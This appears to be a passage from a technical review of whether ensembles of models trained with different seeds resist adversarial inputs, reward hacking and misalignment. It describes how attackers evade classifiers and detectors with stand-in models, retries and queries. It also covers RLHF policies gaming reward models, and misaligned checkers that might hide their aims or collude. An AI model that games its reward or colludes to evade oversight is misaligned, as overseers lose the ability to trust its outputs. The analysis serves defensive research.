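Gmail's key has passed a demanding test, but it has no such proof. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who has the key and weights could succeed, as could one who makes a very large number of queries. They also suspect that scrambling works here because file types differ clearly, and that it might ruin accuracy on subtler tasks. Guarding with a language model would probably be one of those tasks, since most of what the base model learned would be useless on scrambled text.

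### Why studies of image classifiers disagree about seeds

Earlier work on image classifiers seems to support both sides. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of the ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. They altered images to make one copy misclassify them, then tried the same images on each of the others. The table gives averages over all pairs of copies. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with every pixel value as a coordinate.

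| Kind of attack | Average size of the change | Images that defeated the first copy | Share that also defeated the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel | 1.41 | 9,085 | 90% |
| Smallest change that works, first method | 0.18 | 9,085 | 4% |
| First method, continued until the copy is confidently wrong | 0.99 | 9,009 | 83% |
| Smallest change that works, second method | 0.41 | 8,961 | 6% |

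A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each class. An attack that makes the smallest change needed to fool the classifier stops just across a border. A new seed moves the border slightly, which puts most of these images back on the correct side. A larger change crosses the border in both copies. A developer who tests only with the smallest changes will therefore greatly overestimate the protection that a new seed gives.

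No seed was much safer than the others, since the 90% figure varied by only about one percentage point between pairs. The architecture and the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, made more difference. Under the strong attack, only 59% of the images transferred between seeds of VGG11, an older architecture. Changing the optimizer raised the transfer rate for ResNet18 to 98% but lowered it for a variant of VGG11 from 83% to 49%.

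Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, trained networks that differed only in their starting weights and found that each had "its own vulnerable spots". When they ran the same attack on every network and plotted where the altered images lay in relation to the original, the positions were widely scattered.

However, that experiment did not try one network's images on another. An attack stops once it finds one image that works out of a vast number, so attacks on two networks can find different images even if each image would fool both. Ravikumar and colleagues measured transfer directly, and their result is the one that matters to a defender. The two findings are compatible because networks can differ in exactly where their weak spots begin and still share most of them.

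### The best case for seeds

A defender who can vary only the seeds can keep the weights secret, pick a model at random for each query, limit the number of queries and retrain often. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, reported encouraging results for the first two measures. They trained a pool of ten networks from different starting weights and gave the attacker one of them. When the defender used that network, it classified 43.5% of the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network picked at random from the pool got 71.7% right, and a majority vote of all ten got 84.8%, about as accurate as a single network on unaltered images.

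The protection shrank when the attacker could make bigger changes. When the changes were so large that people could hardly recognise the pictures, the three figures were 15.8%, 58.1% and 66.5%. In other tests with the same networks, increasing the pool from ten to 50 made no significant difference.

This was a fairly easy test. The attacker worked on one network and didn't look for changes that would defeat several stand-ins at once. The attack was also weak for its size, since the network it was designed for still classified 43.5% of the images correctly. The strong attack used by Ravikumar and colleagues defeated its first network on nearly every image, with about the same limit on the change to each pixel. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differed and Zhou and colleagues made the attacker aim for a particular wrong class. Still, an attack that barely works on the network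 it was designed for will look even weaker on another model.

#### Picking a model at random

Picking a model at random each time helps an attacker who can retry. Suppose a defender has ten models and an attacker has an input that defeats three of them. The table shows the chance that the input gets through at least once.

| Attempts with the same input | One model, chosen once and kept | A new random choice each time | Majority vote of all ten |
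|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% | 0% |

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote, and compared it with a version that used the same noise for every query. Repeating an attack made it more likely to succeed against the random version but had no effect against the fixed one. For a defence that removes noise from images, one fixed noise pattern kept 67 of the original 88 points of accuracy under attack, and alternating between three patterns kept all 88. Most of the protection therefore came from removing noise from the image, and very little from unpredictability.

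Using one fixed model doesn't stop the attacker either, because the attacker can try different inputs. If five inputs each defeat three of the ten models, independently of one another, there is also an 83% chance that at least one defeats the fixed model. Keeping the same model only forces the attacker to keep finding new inputs. Consulting all ten models is much safer in this example, but it takes ten times as much computation per query.

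Random switching has also done well in some tests. Wang and colleagues built a network with two switching stages, each containing 30 separately trained versions of the same part, and sent every input through one randomly chosen version at each stage. Two strong attacks succeeded 51% and 55% of the time, compared with 100% against other randomised defences. But these averages don't show how well the network would withstand retries. If the attack had a 50% chance of working on each try for every image, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time, whereas retrying wouldn't help if the attack always worked on half the images and never on the rest.

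Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested whether an input that gets past a detector once will do so again when the detector switches between models or replaces them. They submitted each successful input 100 times. Against most of the defences, it worked every time, so the switching made no difference. One defence, StratDef, did vary its answers. On one collection of Windows programs, inputs that had got past it did so again on about 53% of attempts, so an attacker who repeats such an input will usually succeed within two or three attempts.

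#### Limiting queries

A limit on queries protects against an attacker who learns by trial and error, but how strict it has to be depends on the kind of input. Shi and colleagues say that direct query attacks on image classifiers take 10,000 or more queries, each depending on the answers to earlier ones. Rashid and Such evaded most of their malware detectors with an average of fewer than 100 to 150 queries. They explain that a program either has a feature or lacks it, so a single change has a larger effect than slightly adjusting a pixel. Text also consists of separate pieces, so the lower figure may be the better guide for language models, but this is a guess.

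An attacker with stand-in models needs few queries to the detector, or none. Rashid and Such also built stand-ins from a detector's answers to known files, and about a hundred answers were often enough for a high success rate. Their best method succeeded 96% of the time on two collections of Android programs and 42% on the Windows collection, where the attacker had fewer ways to change a program. Stand-ins trained on the detector's answers sometimes imitated it better than those trained on the defender's training data.

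The any-alarm rule, one of the simplest defences in that study, was among the hardest to beat. No attack built on stand-ins evaded it on the Windows collection, though query attacks sometimes did. But it raised false alarms much more often than most of the alternatives, so the researchers doubted it was practical.

#### Retraining often

Retraining a model makes an attacker's knowledge of one run's peculiarities useless, but inputs that defeat most runs will probably defeat the next one too. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied a defender who replaces an image classifier each time someone steals its weights. For each of four tasks, they trained 100 versions from scratch with the same architecture and settings. Each version also learned from some extra images of its own, so the versions should have differed more than if only the seeds had changed. Attacks built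 on stolen versions succeeded 97.2% of the time on those versions and 86.6% of the time on the next one.

Adding a filter that keeps the stolen versions for comparison gave much better results, because the differences between versions were large enough to reveal attacks even though they were too small to stop most of them. The attacker has tuned the input to a stolen version, so it usually produces the wrong answer more strongly on that version than on the new one. The filter measures this gap and blocks the input if the gap is larger than ordinary inputs produce.

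With the filter, the defender could recover from seven to ten thefts before attacks on the next version succeeded more than 20% of the time. Attackers who knew about the filter and tried to avoid it typically reduced this number by less than one. But the filter compares each input only with versions the defender knows were stolen, so it would probably miss inputs an attacker had tuned to private stand-ins.

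### A test protocol

A developer can apply the lessons of these studies in a single test of a proposed set of models. The test should cover the whole system, including the rule that combines the models' answers.

1. Decide what the attacker knows, and test several levels. At the lowest level, the attacker knows the recipe and has similar data but no weights or keys. At the next, one of the deployed models has leaked. At the highest, the attacker has everything. The last level also serves as a check on the test. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined a classifier that had learned to resist simple attacks. It misclassified 26.6% of images altered with the help of its own weights but 36.3% of those altered with another model's. An attacker who has the real weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a result like this means that the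 direct attack is too weak to show how safe the model is.

2. Increase the number of stand-ins until more of them stop helping. If Nasr and colleagues had stopped at one, a new seed would have looked like a good defence. Doubling the number each time and reporting every result shows how much an attacker has to spend. The stand-ins should start from the same base model if it is public, and some should have other architectures. The deployed models must stay out of the attacker's search unless the test assumes a leak. Each of them also needs its own test, because transfer can be lopsided. When Ravikumar and colleagues compared networks trained with two optimizers, one attack transferred 88% of the time in one direction and 15% in the other. They also found that common attacks on ensembles concentrate on a single member. An attack that gave every member equal weight succeeded up to 1.56 times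 as often.

3. Set a query budget that matches real use. Sensible levels for a first test are no queries, 100 and 10,000, with repeated submissions of the same input included in the count. If the system limits queries per account, the budget should allow for an attacker with many accounts. If the defender plans to retrain regularly, the attacker should keep the old stand-ins and successful inputs and try them on the new models.

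4. Fix the success criterion before the test begins. An attack succeeds when the harmful input gets through the whole system and still does what the attacker wants. Shan and colleagues counted a defence as working if attacks succeeded at most 20% of the time. That may be reasonable if every failed attempt is costly for the attacker, but ten independent attempts at 20% have an 89% chance of at least one success. The developer should therefore set a limit for the entire query budget, submit each successful input again many times as Rashid and Such did, and report the rate of false alarms next to the result. The same attacker, with the same budget, should also attack the best single model alone, since the extra models are worth their cost only if they clearly lower that attacker's success.

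## Using several reward models against a policy that exploits them

Ordinary training can also produce a model that exploits its checker. Developers often train a language model, called the policy, using a reward model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. If the policy's scores keep rising but its answers get no better, researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

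Training therefore works like an adaptive attack, although nobody intends one. It uses the real reward model's scores, so it needs no stand-in models, and keeping the seed secret doesn't help. It also makes far more attempts than most attackers could. One training run described below had 20,000 steps with 32 summaries in each, or 640,000 scored attempts. Under these conditions, the reward model has to be accurate on existing human judgements and also, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, reliable on whatever outputs optimization leads to.

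### How optimization finds overrated answers

The simplest method is best-of-*n* selection. The policy writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights stay the same, so the developer can choose only from the answers it writes. If one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates, a set of 64 answers will include that flaw less than 1% of the time.

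Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights, so it can make a rare kind of answer common. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting policy π₀. A large penalty weight λ keeps the two close. This problem has a known exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to study reward errors:

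π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/λ).

In the exact solution, overrating an answer by δ points multiplies its probability by exp(δ/λ), relative to answers with correct scores. For an error of one point, the factor is about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Real RLHF runs fall well short of the exact solution, but they still push probability toward overrated answers.

With several reward models, an answer needs a high combined score. This helps if the models overrate different answers.

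### Twenty-five reward models at each size

The fullest comparison of ensembles that take little compute to build with ones that take much more is *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained T5, an early Google language model, with five seeds at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned every pretrained model with five seeds for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were scoring summaries of Reddit posts, scoring a chatbot's replies for helpfulness, and judging whether news summaries were consistent with the article.

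The 25 models performed almost equally on held-out data. At the largest size, they agreed with human raters on 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences appeared when the team optimized against them, which is another case of underspecification.

Each of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, and the others then scored its choices. Selection improved the average summary by 2.21 points according to the choosing model's own scores, 1.96 points according to models with the same base, and 1.68 points according to models from other pretraining runs. Scoring with a model from a separate pretraining run therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain, while scoring with a model that shared the same base removed less than half as much.

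Fine-tuning seeds still caused much of the disagreement. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed 43% of the time if they shared a base model and 60% of the time if they didn't. At the smallest size, the figures were 31% and 55%, so the fine-tuning seed accounted for a larger share of the disagreement in larger models. Zhong and colleagues found the same trend in BERT. In this respect, reward models are more like BERT classifiers than like the chatbots in the jailbreak study, where a new fine-tuning run made almost no difference.

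The reward models disagreed more as RLHF moved the policy away from its starting point. Every 2,000 steps, the team took five new summaries of each post and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell more with a weak penalty, and it was substantially lower between models from different pretraining runs.

The team next combined reward models in groups of five and averaged their scores. They selected each answer from 64 summaries or 32 chatbot replies. The table shows the win rate, the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected answer above an answer from the original policy.

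| Task | Weights in each reward model | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful replies | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful replies | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
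| Helpful replies | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

At the largest size, using reward models from separate pretraining runs raised the win rate on summaries by 4.7 points, and using models that differed only in fine-tuning seed raised it by 2.0. On helpfulness, the gains were 3.7 and 2.6 points. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore gave about 43% of the benefit on summaries and 70% on helpfulness, with a small fraction of the compute.

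A single larger reward model is another option. On summaries, one model with 3 billion weights did as well as five separately pretrained models with 770 million each (3.85 billion in total). On helpfulness, the five smaller models did slightly better. A developer who can afford several pretraining runs should therefore also consider one bigger run.

The larger reward model that decided the winners was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. The team also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, to judge the largest models' choices. Both kinds of ensemble still did significantly better than single models. Ensembles from separate pretraining runs did significantly better than ensembles from different fine-tuning seeds on summaries, but not on helpfulness.

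Separate pretraining runs made more difference under the stronger pressure of RLHF. On the helpfulness task, the team halved λ from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models. The larger model's average score for the policy's replies fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when a single reward model had guided training, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with five pretraining seeds.

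### Means, medians and penalties

There are several ways to combine the scores. The table applies four of them to three invented answers.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Poor, but one model overrates it | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.70 | 0.1 |
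| Poor, but all five overrate it | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.86 | 1.8 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the good answer. The other three rules avoid this mistake because they ignore a single extreme score or penalise disagreement. But the answer that every model overrates ranks first under all four rules.

The scores also need a common zero point. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, so adding ten points to all its scores for that prompt would leave its predictions unchanged. Such a shift doesn't affect which answer has the highest mean score across models, but it can make the median or lowest score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

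In their tests, the choice of rule made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found a similar result with five newer reward models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct solution. Selecting by the mean of the five scores gave a correct solution for 12 problems. The best single reward model gave nine, and none of the more elaborate rules gave more than 13. None of these differences from the mean was statistically significant.

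Five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over all possible choices of judge. But even the best rule failed to pick a correct solution on 31 of the 44 problems where one was available. The solutions came from a very weak model, so results might differ with a stronger policy.

### Errors that every reward model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also found several habits that policies picked up from RLHF even when the reward models came from five separate pretraining runs.

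- On the helpfulness task, replies containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a vague summary has less in it that could be wrong.

Raters may like some longer summaries or lists, so these changes are not always harmful. But they went far beyond anything in the preference data, and the reward models kept scoring them highly.

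Summary length shows how this can happen. In the preference data, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than those they rejected. Suppose five reward models learn that each extra unit of length adds 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points. They agree closely on ordinary summaries. When the policy makes a summary *L* units longer, their mean score rises by *L* and the standard deviation by only 0.14*L*. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves 0.86*L*, so the combined score still rises with every extra unit. The variance grows faster, as 0.02*L*², but subtracting half of it gives *L* − 0.01*L*², which starts to fall only after 50 units.

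Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is often a good guide to their uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data. Far from those data, where RLHF moves the policy, disagreement tends to be too low because the models can all extrapolate the same trend.

The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies. When the team used each of the five reward models alone, lists increased to about 50% with only three of them. Averaging all five still produced about 50%, so including the other two did not prevent the increase.

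#### Why more models do not remove a shared error

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as a developer averages the scores of more reward models from the same recipe, the policy's true performance converges to what it would be if the developer had used the average over all the recipe's possible runs. Independent errors average out at a rate of 1/√*n*, but any bias in the average over all possible runs remains, however many models the developer adds. This shared bias has the same effect here as an input with θ(*x*) = 1 has on a set of checkers.

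Afrin and Shihab connect this to the amount of search. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error across the candidate answers, and *n*_eff the effective number of independent judges. The average error then has variance σ²/*n*_eff. If large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, and prompt-wide offsets are set aside, the expected amount by which the winner of *K* candidates is overrated is at most

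σ√(2 ln *K* / *n*_eff).

In one test, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The limit for four such judges and 512 candidates is then the same as for one judge and 64 candidates, since 64^1.5 = 512. Searching eight times as many candidates can therefore cancel the whole advantage of three extra judges.

### Why two earlier studies reached different conclusions

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more optimistic, although the models in each of their ensembles differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Their main tests used five reward models with 44 million weights each and selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30%, or about 70% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance, prevented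 overoptimization altogether in best-of-*n* selection. Taking the mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy.

In RLHF, these cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own but needed a small KL penalty weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

The test was easier than real use in one important respect, because its labelling mistakes were random. A larger reward model with 7 billion weights stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training data for the smaller reward models and measured the final quality. To imitate disagreement among people, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Random mistakes aren't biased towards any particular kind of answer, so averaging can remove much of their effect.

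People's mistakes are often systematic. In an earlier summarisation project, for example, hurried raters seem to have preferred summaries that copied sentences from the article, because those were easy to check, and the model learned to copy. Every member of an ensemble would learn the same preference from such data. The large reward model may have shared some of the small ones' errors, in which case it would have scored those errors as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, so their less favourable result is the better guide.

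Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models shows where they are wrong. They fine-tuned up to 42 copies of one base model, each with a new random output layer and usually its own random half of the summary comparisons. Disagreement was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation rose from 0.25 with three models to at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation. They also used disagreement to choose which summaries people should compare next, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

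They suspected that the shared base model made the copies too similar, and proposed pretraining several base models. The later T5 experiments partly support this. Even if the scores give only a weak warning of errors, averaging them can still be useful, because it can cancel some independent errors without anyone knowing which answers contain them.

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among judges is not a complete warning signal, even when the judges are built on separate base models. If every judge overrates an answer by *h* points, the scores are the same as if the answer were *h* points better and the judges were right. No calculation that uses only the judges' scores can tell these two situations apart.

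Since 2023, much of the work on ensembles has tried to reduce the memory and computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that do this by giving one network several output layers, adding a small set of trainable weights for each member, or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. But when all the members start from one base model, these designs still have the limitation that Gleave and Irving suspected.

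### Judges from different developers

Studies from 2026 have tested larger differences than a new seed, including base models from different companies. A reward model keeps some of its base model's biases after training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about love and relationships. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings.

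A reward model built on another developer's base model can add differences that come from pretraining. But reward models that generally score answers differently may still overrate the same bad answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, wrote a solution, and an evaluator model answered whether it was correct. The reward increased with the probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with stock assertions that the answer was correct.

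The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had learned empty reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators accepted.

Judges from different developers can also share a tendency to reject good answers, and training can make this worse. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges had to be strict, because models trained with lenient ones never learned to say "I don't know".

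Before training, the Llama model could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia. Among its 750 training questions, it correctly answered 12 about the capitals of other former states, but one strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased the knowledge.

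A majority vote of five judges from different developers rejected ten or eleven of the same 12 answers, and at least 85% of the category was still lost. The usual measures didn't reveal the problem because the models refused about as many known answers overall as models trained with equally strict random rejections, but their refusals were concentrated in a few kinds of question. The study covered short factual answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to longer writing.

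### Adding information from outside the ensemble

If the judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error, the developer needs another source of information about quality, and even a little can be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse, which averaging across four model families had not done. When the evaluator saw the true answer in 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable.

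Yue and Vance found that a judge with access to the reference answers caused no loss of capitals. They also tried replacing the judge with the untrained model's own majority answer. If at least 20 of its 32 answers to a training question agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This worked about as well as a real answer key in five of six tests, and the models refused only about a tenth of the capitals they knew. In the sixth, the untrained model was often confidently wrong and the method needed a stricter threshold, so the developer still has to check a labelled sample.

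For tasks with no answer key, such as writing summaries or advice, the developer can ask people to rate new outputs from the policy at regular points during training, since ratings of the original policy's outputs don't cover what it has since learned to write. Comparing the length, copying and format of the new outputs with the preference data is cheaper, and would have exposed the policy's habits in the T5 experiments. A judge outside the ensemble can also help, preferably one that has not learned from the same preferences. In those experiments, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 reward model did.

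## When the models themselves may be misaligned

A misaligned checker may let an attack through on purpose, unlike a reward model that overrates long summaries by mistake. Measuring how often models fail together gives little warning of this, because a model that hides its aims can behave well on every test.

Three questions decide whether a second model would help, and they need separate answers.

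1. Do runs of one recipe acquire different goals?
2. Do some runs turn out aligned and others misaligned?
3. If two misaligned models have different goals, does that stop them from cooperating against people?

A goal here means an outcome that a model pursues competently across many situations. Two runs could produce models that have different goals but are both misaligned. The second model then protects people only if the two don't cooperate.

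The formula for joint failures applies to alignment too. If a share *M* of a recipe's possible runs are misaligned, the probability that *n* separate runs are all misaligned is E[*M*ⁿ], averaged over the possible values of *M*. A developer might estimate a 10% risk that a single model is misaligned. If exactly a tenth of runs are misaligned, two runs will both be misaligned 1% of the time. But the 10% could also be the chance that the recipe misaligns every model it produces, and otherwise it misaligns none. The chance that all runs are misaligned is then 10%, whether the developer trains two models or a hundred.

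### Alike in what?

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the advanced AI systems in use at any one time will probably be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. His reasons are largely economic. Training a leading system costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and fine-tune them for new jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent that system than to train their own. Competitors who train their own will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, and this may pass on its alignment or misalignment.

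If Hubinger is right, nobody can count on an aligned model to catch a misaligned one, because the two will rarely exist at the same time. Misaligned systems could also coordinate easily and wait to act until they were likely to succeed together.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that the systems will share algorithms but denied that this makes them similarly aligned. Shah expected developers to fine-tune them on very different data for different jobs, and expected alignment to depend heavily on that data. Shah therefore wanted people who call AI systems alike to specify whether they mean in algorithms, fine-tuning data or alignment. Shah still expected most systems to be similarly aligned, because people will try to align them.

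Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters less once a system is general enough to do everything its developer needs, because it then mostly selects which task the system does. If the system already has some other aim, it will keep that aim in every task. Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3, an early large language model. Hubinger was unsure but thought it would become true once a system was a fairly coherent optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. Shah doubted that systems would become like that, so they disagreed largely about what future AI will be like.

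Hubinger also gave a reason to expect little benefit from changing the seed. If the basic training process stays the same, different runs will usually acquire similar unintended goals, because training favours some kinds of goal, such as simple ones, over others.

### Path dependence

How much a new seed can change depends on path dependence, which is how sensitive a trained model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small accidents early in a run can determine which of several solutions the model reaches, and later training doesn't reverse this. Models trained with different seeds should then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and they may fall into distinct groups, as the fine-tuned BERT models did. When path dependence is low, training favours one solution so strongly that runs reach it regardless of such accidents, so different seeds should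 produce models with much the same goals.

If path dependence is high, *M* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A second run may then be aligned even if the first was not, but developers learn little about one run by testing another. If path dependence is low, *M* is close to 0 or 1. A developer who found one run to be aligned could then expect the others to be aligned too, while one who found a misaligned run would have to change the training recipe.

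A training recipe can have high path dependence for one property and low for another. For instance, every run could produce a model with the same grammar, while the response to an unusual request varies by chance from run to run. Agreement between runs is weak evidence of low path dependence, because the runs may differ on inputs that nobody has tried.

### Agents that pursued different objects

The clearest case of seeds changing what a model pursues comes from a simple video game. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents that saw only pixels, rewarding them for reaching a yellow line in a maze. They then replaced the yellow line with two new objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem. An agent that had learned to seek lines should go to the red line, and one that had learned to seek yellow should go to the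 gem.

An earlier team had run this test in larger mazes with several seeds, and the agents reliably went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, which cut the time for one run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the researchers could tell a different preference from a loss of skill.

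When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the researchers changed the red line to green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Agents that behaved similarly in the first test therefore pursued different objects in the second, and they kept most of their skill.

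The explanation has more to do with colour than with shape. A computer stores an image as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for red, green or both, and training doesn't strongly favour any of these. An agent that looks for green will probably go to a green line, which makes it seem to prefer lines. In a version with black backgrounds, the researchers offered 100 new agents a red line and a green one, and the agents divided roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. The agents' choice between these two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line, so colour was probably not the whole explanation.

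Another 512 agents learned to find a white line, which contains all three colours. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one run in 500 acquires some odd goal, two independent runs would both acquire it only once in 250,000 attempts, so a second run would protect very well against rare accidents of this kind.

The agents' task left the choice of colour completely open, which may be unusual. Language models learn from far more varied data, which should rule out many arbitrary solutions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also caution that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about shape. The study shows that a seed can determine an agent's apparent goal, but does not estimate how often this happens in larger models.

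### Emergent misalignment across runs

Experiments on language models usually create misalignment by fine-tuning. A model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to praise dictators or recommend crimes when asked about other things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original experiment, which used 6,000 examples of insecure code. The effect largely disappeared when the examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

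Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether the effect depends on the seed. They used two seeds to fine-tune 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code.

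By this standard, two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The table shows how much lower the five affected models scored after fine-tuning on insecure code.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
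| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Every score dropped with both seeds, and only the size of the drop differed, so the results don't show that three of the models came out aligned with one seed and misaligned with the other. The count of three depends largely on the threshold for significance. Two seeds are also too few to estimate *M* for any of these models.

Seeds also seem to affect when misalignment appears. The researchers saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last one that was not significantly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, that copy came from step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. If a developer had stopped both runs around step 20, one might have passed the test and the other failed. But both were heading for the same result, so choosing the run that passed would provide little protection if training continued.

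The content of the data mattered more than the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. The fine-tuning did much more than select a task, which supports Shah's view that alignment depends on fine-tuning data, at least in current models.

#### Looking for a different outcome

Even if the seed makes little difference, some other change to training might give a better result from the same data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a result by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under different learning schedules, which set how much the weights are adjusted at each point in training. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the adjustments, which might move a model from one solution to another.

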